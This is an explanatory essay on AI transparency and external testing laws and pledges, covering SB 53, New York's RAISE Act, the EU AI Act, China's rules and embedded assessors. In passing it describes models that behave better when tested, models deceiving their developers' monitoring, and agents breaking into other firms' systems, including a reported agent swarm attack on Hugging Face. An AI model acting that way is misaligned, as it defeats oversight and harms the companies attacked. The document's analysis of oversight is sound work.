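# AI transparency and external testing: what governments and independent evaluators ask for, and how it works

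## What is asked of AI developers, by whom and why

AI transparency and external testing are two ways for people outside an AI company to find out how dangerous its systems are. Transparency means that the company discloses what it knows about the risks. *External testing* means that people who do not work for the company examine a model or the safeguards around it. The debate over both concerns a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, or by a similar test, because "most capable" is not precise enough. The company that trains a model is its *developer*.

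A developer knows far more about its model than anyone else. Its staff chose the training data, ran the safety tests and saw the results that looked bad, and they have often used the model in their own work before releasing it to customers. Outsiders get the finished product and whatever the company decides to publish. Companies may withhold even simple facts. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, collected answers from developers in its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). One company called the size of its safety staff confidential, another listed four people in two teams, and a third wrote that it had "multiple teams" but gave no number.

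Governments have to make rules about AI while the evidence is uncertain. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in a bad policy, while acting too late may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favour letting companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the means to check. Checks matter because a company that has spent a great deal on a model has a strong incentive to interpret ambiguous test results favourably, which can mislead the public even if nobody lies.

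### Four demands that people often confuse

Calls for more openness from AI developers include at least four separate demands: that a developer publish information, report privately to a government, give outside testers access, and submit to an audit. People who make these demands tend to use "transparency", "third-party assessment" and "audits" interchangeably. To see how the demands differ, suppose a developer releases a new model and claims that the model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyber attack.

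The claim could mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but the developer has trained it to refuse such requests and put filters around it. The difference matters because a determined user may get past the refusals, and someone who steals a copy of the model can run it without the filters.

If the developer only has to publish, the evidence will probably appear in its *system card*, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A card might report that the model solved 3 of 40 hacking exercises. Security specialists can judge whether the exercises were hard enough for the score to be informative, and if criminals are using the model a month later, everyone can look up what the company claimed. But readers cannot see tests that the company left out. Its engineers may have run the exercises again with better tools and more attempts,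 and the model may have solved 19. Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to show the most it can do, with tools, prompting or further training. A low score after weak elicitation partly reflects the testers' effort, and readers mostly have to take the developer's word for how hard it tried.

Published accounts can also be too general to check. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a self-report on the website of the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), lists "internal testing, red teaming, and external collaborations" among its evaluation methods. *Red teaming* means deliberately attacking a system to find where it fails. Readers can't tell from the list who attacked what, for how long, or with what result.

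Some evidence should not be published, because the transcript of a successful intrusion is almost a set of instructions, so developers are asked to report it privately to government. In the invented case, the developer could give officials the score of 19 and the software flaws that the model found, and officials could warn the makers of that software before attackers learn of the flaws. An agency that hears from several developers might also notice a pattern that no single company would see. But the public learns nothing from a private report, and officials still have only the developer's own account. If the engineers never tried the better tools, the developer would not have the score of 19 to report. It is also not obvious that a company would volunteer bad news. The Future of Life Institute treated this as an open question, asking developers whether they had a written policy of notifying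 outside authorities when tests put a model beyond the company's own limit for unacceptable risk.

Outside testers can run the exercises themselves, and a single success at a serious attack is enough to refute the claim that the model "cannot" do it. Failure proves much less, because the testers may have had a week where a criminal group has a year, or may have had an early version of the model. The results also depend on the testers' access. With *black-box access*, an evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. *White-box access* extends to the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its activations (the values it computes while working on an input). If the model refuses, a black-box tester may be unable to tell whether it lacks the skill or is holding it back, which was the ambiguity in the original claim. Testers also worry about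 *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, because a model that behaves better under test than in ordinary use could mislead even competent testers.

The purpose of a test also matters. In 2025 OpenAI described how specialists from the US government's testing institute had searched for security holes in its agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. The specialists tested whether an attacker could exploit these products, including ChatGPT Agent. Whether the products could help an attacker is a separate question, and someone who heard only that the government had tested them might easily confuse the two.

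An *audit* is a check of a company's practices against a stated standard, and an auditor might complete one without prompting the model at all. If the developer's safety policy requires engineers to test the final version of the model with the best tools available and show the results to a named executive before release, the auditor reads the logs and interviews the staff to check that they did. This is how the auditor would discover the missing 19, or find that the score of 3 belonged to a version two months older than the one on sale. But passing this audit doesn't show that the policy is adequate, since a company can fully comply with a weak policy and still release a model that writes working attacks.

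Companies can keep these things separate when they draft their own rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has separate headings for reports on models, external reporting of serious safety incidents, input from outside experts and assessment of the framework itself. The confusion tends to arise in public promises, where "independent" and "third-party" can refer to many different arrangements.

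### The people involved

Developers hold the information and, where no law says otherwise, decide who may see it. Two kinds of government body are easily confused. *Government institutes* test models. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI and before that the US AI Safety Institute. *Regulators* enforce laws, and can demand documents or impose penalties where a statute lets them. An institute may have the engineers to run the 40 hacking exercises but no power to insist on running them, while a regulator may have the power but not the engineers.

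*Independent evaluators* are non-government organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that test models or review developers' safety claims. They usually need the developer's cooperation to see anything that an ordinary customer cannot. *Auditors* also need a standard to check against. Some experts interviewed for the Reuters article *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026) warned that without agreed standards and legislation, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems.

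*Unaffiliated researchers*, at universities or on their own, have no agreement with the developer. They work through the public product, sometimes for a bounty that the company pays for reporting flaws. They have the least access of any group, but no company can edit what they write.

### From the 2023 pledges to evaluators inside the companies

Most of these demands appeared in July 2023 as voluntary commitments from seven companies, announced by President Joe Biden's administration. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy campaign group EPIC, names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

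The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the July pledges, contains eight commitments. Four concern outside scrutiny, but none of the eight requires an audit. The companies promised red teaming by their own staff and by outsiders, covering areas such as biological and chemical risks, cyber capabilities and a model's capacity to copy itself. They promised to work towards sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to bypass safeguards. They also promised to offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses, and to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations and limitations.

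The wording left the companies a lot of room. They would draw on "independent domain experts" for red teaming, but they could choose the experts themselves. They would publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as disclosure was responsible, and the text named nobody else to judge that. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On the day of the announcement, AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

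Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, called the pledges "a first step" in an interview in KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. The companies meant the pledges to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. According to the article, this was the first time that all seven had committed to let outside experts test their systems before release, though some had already done so. OpenAI reported later that year that, before GPT-4's release, external red-teamers had tested whether it could help with weapons of mass destruction, as well as its cyber risk and risks from tool use and self-replication.

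OpenAI wrote that account for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Around the time of the summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute. Until then, most outside testers had been experts whom a company recruited for the occasion. The institutes were to be permanent bodies with their own testing staff, but they still needed a company's consent to get access to its models. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI and other companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, the written policies that set out how they assess and limit serious risks. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI safety* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the US institute early access to the company's next major model in a post on X that summer.

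In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that disclosure was not enough and described political institutions as very slow. Anthropic had supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he changed his view of what the law should require after seeing how Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, affected cybersecurity. He now wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He also wanted a government agency that could block or withdraw a model, much as aviation authorities can ground an unsafe aircraft.

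During the summer, AI agents under test reached real systems. In the most serious case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave the attack as one of two reasons for companies to improve their models more slowly. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. Both dangers can arise inside a company before it releases anything, so a test of the finished product may come too late to catch them.

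His plan had three steps. The first was for every frontier developer to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators such as METR. An outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to some internal systems and staff, is called an *embedded assessor*. The assessors would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help judge the alignment of its models (roughly, whether they pursue what their makers intend) and of the processes that train them. Anthropic immediately committed to this step and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The second and third steps concerned coordination, first between companies in democratic countries and then between governments.

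The proposal spans the four demands. Assessors would act as auditors when they check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (Amodei's phrase, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). They would act as testers when they examine a model's alignment. In the invented case, they could ask for every run of the hacking exercises, find the 19, and then try for a higher score themselves. It is less certain whether the public would hear of it. Reuters reported that Amodei wanted evaluators to be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", but developers also want *redaction*, the removal of information from a report at the developer's request before it is published.

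Altman answered within days. He called employee-like access for independent evaluators a good idea and said that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Both promises were voluntary and created no legal duty.

Amodei had compared the assessors to the supervisors whom some banking regulators place among a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejected the comparison, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect because serious government penalties back them up, while an evaluator who is there by invitation has no such backing. He also thought it telling that Amodei, despite his alarm, had not delayed Anthropic's stock market flotation. The first objection seems right about what happens after an assessor finds a problem. But an assessor with no power to punish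 can still find problems by reading the logs, at least for as long as the company lets them stay.

Others accepted the offer but argued over its terms. Within a week, a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for evaluators inside the two companies (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). When OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors in November, safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

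The same month, Amodei (2026) moved from pledges to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and take in embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from building ever better AI entirely by itself, and it would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the premise that careful operations and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and he considers even Anthropic's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a model could be too dangerous to build even if an assessor confirmed that the company had kept all its promises.

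## What the laws require developers to disclose

The laws now in force require much less than Amodei proposed in November. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first American statute on frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Critics of SB 1047 objected to its new liability for harm caused by AI, its requirement that developers build a shutdown capability into models, and its identity checks on cloud computing customers (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). SB 53 contains none of these and relies mostly on disclosure.

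### Who and what SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later training by the same developer. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Because this threshold is based on revenue, not spending, a start-up could train a very capable model with its investors' money and still have to provide little more than a basic report.

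The duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

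So SB 53 covers a model that helps a person build a weapon, but it covers hacking only if the model runs the attack more or less alone. In the previous section's invented case, the developer claimed that its model could not help anyone carry out a serious cyber attack. SB 53 would require evidence on only part of that claim.

### One model, from training to an incident

Suppose this developer has revenue of $2 billion and in March starts training a new model that will exceed the threshold. It must already have a *frontier AI framework* on its website, a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it uses third parties to assess risks. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change,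 along with the reasons for it, within 30 days. It doesn't have to tell anyone that training has begun.

The framework can also be weak. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill set no standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company could apparently meet the requirement on third parties by writing that it does not use any.

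By June the company's engineers are using the unfinished model to write code. The company must now send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency, a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

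The company must publish a transparency report by the day the model goes on sale in September. The report can be part of the model's system card. Every frontier developer must give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the other steps it took under its framework, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

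That last requirement is minimal. The company need not name the evaluators, describe their access, or report whether they agreed with its conclusions, and it could lawfully report that none were involved. Giving the model to outside testers before release does not trigger the report, because the statute's definition of deployment excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

The company would take a legal risk by reporting only the 3 hacking exercises its model solved at first, and not the 19 it solved with better tools. The summary must cover the results of assessments made under the framework, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The company would have to defend the omission only if someone outside it learned of the 19, and it might then argue that the second run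 was an informal experiment outside its framework.

In November the model, working as an agent, breaks into another firm's servers and copies its customer records. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. But the statute recognises only four kinds of incident:

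- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

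Nobody was hurt in the November break-in, and the damage is far below a billion dollars, so the company does not have to report it to the state unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth item describes. The company also would not have to report a rival's theft of the weights if nobody was injured.

Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that SB 53 did not cover. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security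 and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November include wider incident reporting and baseline standards set by the state instead of the companies (Random Lengths News, 2026, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*). These are still proposals, and the four definitions remain the law.

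An employee might still tell the state about the break-in or the missing 19. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's full text of the statute, protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An engineer on another team who overheard the score would have to rely on California's general whistleblower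 law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. They apply to large developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a misleading statement, fail to report an incident or do not follow their own framework. For any company large enough to be liable, a single penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, though they must also publish basic reports and report incidents.

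### How New York's law differs

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one the following March. The final version uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and long passages of the two statutes are nearly identical. The main differences are these:

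| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten |
| Incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office agrees to |
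| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement of ownership and contacts, and pay the office's costs |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on serious risks | No provision |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Further disclosure duties | Need new legislation | The state office may add them by regulation |

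The 72-hour deadline has attracted the most attention, but the text printed by the New York State Senate (2026) defines a critical safety incident just as California's law does, so the November break-in would not have to be reported in New York either. The office's power to make regulations may matter more than the deadline in the long run, because the office can require more information, including about what happened after an incident, without waiting for the legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that earlier drafts of California's law gave the Attorney General power to revise its definitions, but the final version only has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

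New York also weakened its law before it took effect. The original Act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. To prepare to enforce the amended law, the state has opened a registration portal, and its Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026 (National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026)).

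### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers more models, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer that puts such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, and must provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model the information they need, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

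The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary, but gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with their mandatory duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

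Signatories send the AI Office a *model report* when they put a model with systemic risk on the market. California requires summaries of tests and results, but in the European report the developer must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and set out its safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. In the invented case, it would have to explain how far a score of 3 is below the level that would worry it, and whether better tools could close the gap. An engineer who knew of the 19 could see at once that the argument had failed. Signatories need to publish only a summary of the report, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

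The Code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident. A developer has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Stealing a model's weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured. The November break-in would probably fall under the five-day rule too, if the model was on sale in Europe.

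The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026 and issued its first binding requests for information that month. In each request, the Commission must state the purpose, the information it wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Fines under this part of the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the invented developer, 3% would be $60 million.

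Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives the documents that a developer has prepared for it, while the Commission can request records that the developer would not have volunteered, such as a list of every run of the hacking exercises and the tools used in each. The Commission still relies on the company to produce a complete list, but a false answer to a precise question is easier to punish than an omission from a summary.

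### What officials can check in a document the developer wrote

The reasoning behind SB 53 is known as "trust but verify", a phrase that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied to AI. Companies design the precautions and government bodies check their claims, a division of labour that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues favour in the Carnegie report of November 2026. The evidence gathered this way should help legislators write better rules later, so the law has some value even if it prevents no accident in its first year. Since working on the report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the Californian office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI.

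Officials can check some things from documents alone, such as whether a framework exists and covers the ten subjects, and whether a company explained a change to it. Comparing documents is more useful. If a company promises in its framework to test for autonomous hacking before each release, and the release report doesn't mention such a test, the company has either breached its framework or left the test out of the report. A confidential summary in June that describes the model as a capable hacker would seem inconsistent with a reassuring system card in September. Officials who read reports from five developers may also notice that one tests far less than the others.

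All of these checks can only detect contradictions, and a careful company can write documents that are consistent but wrong. If every document left out the 19, an official would be no more able to find it than a reader of the system card. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to inspect logs or run tests. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and that enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. This seems a fair description of the text. The Attorney General can also investigate by other means, such as subpoenas. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported one, but it followed incidents that were already public.

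Holding companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to make vague ones. Suppose that one company's framework commits it to testing the final version of each model with the best tools available, and another's commits it to "appropriate testing". The first company could be penalized for lapses that wouldn't break the second company's promise, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording. New York's requirement of detail discourages such vagueness, and a regulator who publicly compared the frameworks might too, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the tests themselves.

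Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this. They consider it an open question how detailed frameworks should be, and write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They see SB 53 as a first step. I am more critical of the statute because, as it stands, it relies on trust in developers and leaves most of the verification to later laws.

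### What developers disclose in practice

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities published in December 2025, gives a rough picture of what companies disclose about their main models. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell to 40, from 58 in 2024, but the researchers had changed some of the indicators and added new companies since then, so the fall doesn't come only from greater secrecy.

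Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the models o3 and o4-mini, gives the company's disclosure for each indicator, the score and an invented answer that would have earned the point. The standard is often modest. One significant figure would have been enough for the amount of computation used in the final training run, but OpenAI had not disclosed the amount. It wrote of "rigorous filtering" in the processing of its training data, but the scorers found no substantive information in that. Of the first 29 indicators, which cover training data, computation, energy use and similar matters, OpenAI met one, by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it.

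These scores measure openness, not safety, so a company could score 95 with a dangerous model. SB 53 took effect after the index appeared, and its release reports don't have to include any of the information in those 29 indicators. The missing figure for computation still matters to the law because it determines which models count as frontier models. Outsiders have to estimate it or take the developer's word. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem. From 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year and consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered.

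### Secrets, burden and conflicting laws

Both state laws let developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years, which preserves the evidence for an investigator. The most sensitive reports go to officials in confidence. These rules largely address the concern that a detailed safety report could give away trade secrets or help attackers, but the company still makes the first decision about what is secret. No official has to approve a redaction, and a reader can't tell whether it hides a real security concern or an embarrassing result.

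The disclosures that companies complain about are probably inexpensive to write for a business with $500 million in revenue, especially as it can use a system card that it would have published anyway. Uncertainty about the rules is a stronger objection. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, points out that SB 53 starts the 15-day clock when a developer "discovers" an incident but never defines the word. If an engineer sees something odd in a log and the company needs two weeks to work out that a model had deceived its monitors, it is unclear which date counts as the discovery. The guide also noted that the state had given interim contact details but had not yet released its official reporting system. State guidance could solve both problems without weakening the duty to report. New York's wording already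 helps with the first, since its clock starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

The most politically influential objection is that fifty states could write fifty different laws. In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. IAPP said the order threatened Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. Wiener replied that it was "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

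So far the laws conflict less than the objection suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and elsewhere. A company can usually satisfy two states by following the stricter rule. For example, a report filed within New York's 72-hour deadline would normally meet California's too, though the company would still have to file in both states. Illinois also requires independent audits from 2027, and complying with the other two states' laws will not meet that requirement (The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026)).

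Some of the duplication could end without a new federal statute. California and New York may each accept compliance with a federal standard for incident reports, if that standard is at least substantially equivalent to their own. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Wiener would go further and make SB 53 the national standard. That would spare companies the second filing, but a developer still might not have to report that its model had broken into another firm's servers.

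## Laws, bills and pledges that call for outside testing or audit

An official who only reads the invented developer's documents cannot tell that its model solved 19 hacking exercises rather than 3. A tester who reran the exercises or an auditor who read the logs might find out. Some governments now require outside testing or audits, members of the US Congress have proposed requiring them, and six large American companies have promised to hire auditors. The table starts with the most binding rules and ends with the companies' promise.

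| | Who examines | When | What they examine | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The European Commission or experts it appoints | When documents leave doubts, or to investigate a systemic risk | The model, including its source code | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| China's generative AI rules (in force) | The provider or a firm it hires, then the internet regulator | Before a public service starts | The service's answers, training data and algorithms | The regulator can suspend the service |
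| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 | The developer's safety practices | The developer breaks state law |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary to sign) | Independent external evaluators | Before release, with further access afterwards | The model, for each systemic risk | The developer must show compliance with the Act another way |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | The National Security Agency | Before first release and after substantial changes | The model, its training, safety tests and deployment plans | The developer generally may not release the model |
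| White House Accord (pledge) | An external auditor or evaluator | Companies hire one by 31 December 2026 | The company's own controls | The Accord has no penalty |

### The European Commission's power to test

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model itself in only two cases: when the documents it has obtained leave doubt about whether the developer complies with the Act, and when it is investigating a systemic risk to the Union. Such an investigation may follow a warning from the office's advisory panel of independent scientists.

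If those scientists suspect that the invented developer's 40 exercises were too easy, or that its engineers did not try very hard, the AI Office can first discuss the internal tests with the company. If doubts remain, the Commission can formally request access to the model, stating its reasons, a deadline and the fine for refusing. It may ask for the source code, as well as access through the interface that software uses to send the model inputs or by other technical means. It can also appoint outside experts to do the work. Those experts could give the model better tools and more attempts, and reach 19 without a whistleblower's help.

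The Commission could fine this company up to $60 million for refusing access, the same maximum as for giving it false information. If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in Europe, which could cost the company more than the fine.

The Commission doesn't have to use this power, though, and developers don't need its approval before they release a model, so a model could be on sale for years without the AI Office testing it. The threat of a test may still make companies more careful about what they put in their reports, but only if the office has enough skilled engineers to make it credible.

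### Outside evaluators under the European Code

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but it lets developers use their own staff. Signatories to the Code of Practice promise that qualified independent evaluators will also test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must have "appropriate access", a phrase that leaves a lot to negotiation.

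The Code has two exemptions from outside evaluation. A signatory can skip it for a particular risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment. A signatory can also skip it if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

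Both exemptions have sensible purposes. Without the first, a company would have to bring in outsiders for every minor variant of a model they had already examined. Without the second, a shortage of specialists in, say, radiological weapons could delay a release indefinitely. But the first exemption depends on the developer's own comparison, based partly on quick benchmarks. For example, the previous model might have solved 4 of the 40 exercises, while the new one can solve 19 but appears to solve 3 because of weak elicitation. The developer may then conclude that the new model is no more dangerous and not bring in the outside evaluators for cyber risk, who were the people most likely to discover the error.

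The developer must justify the comparison in the model report, so the AI Office can question it. A signatory that ignores the duty must prove its compliance with the Act some other way, as Meta already must. Meta has not promised under the Code to admit outside evaluators, but the Commission can still demand access to its models under Article 92.

### China's assessment before launch

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that the public can use. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment before the service starts. It must also file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire a third party. Regulators can inspect the service, and the provider must then explain its training data and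 algorithms and give them technical help. They can order corrections, or suspend the service if the provider refuses.

The tests mostly concern content. China's 2024 technical requirements list 31 kinds of risk, from material that violates "core socialist values" to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A chatbot could pass even if it were highly capable of hacking. The measures also exclude models that a company uses only internally, so they would not cover an unreleased model that already writes the company's code.

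### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

Most of the new American state laws rely on published plans and incident reports. Illinois added safety audits, as the law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The state's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The Paypers, a trade news site, reported that the requirement starts in 2027, which may be when the law itself takes effect.

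An annual audit comes too late to stop a release. If the invented developer's model went on sale in September 2028 and the auditors arrived the following spring, they might find the missing 19 in the logs, but customers would have been using the model for half a year. The audit could still change how the company tested its next model, and engineers who expect an auditor to read their logs may be less likely to leave out a bad result. But a pass would mean little if the auditors judged the company against its own weak framework.

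California has started by setting up a state registry for AI auditors under AB 1405. Crowell & Moring describe the state's new laws, which include SB 813, as creating a process to validate AI auditors. This is different from requiring developers to hire an auditor, but a state that wants to require audits later, or a company that wants one now, will need some way to tell which auditors are competent.

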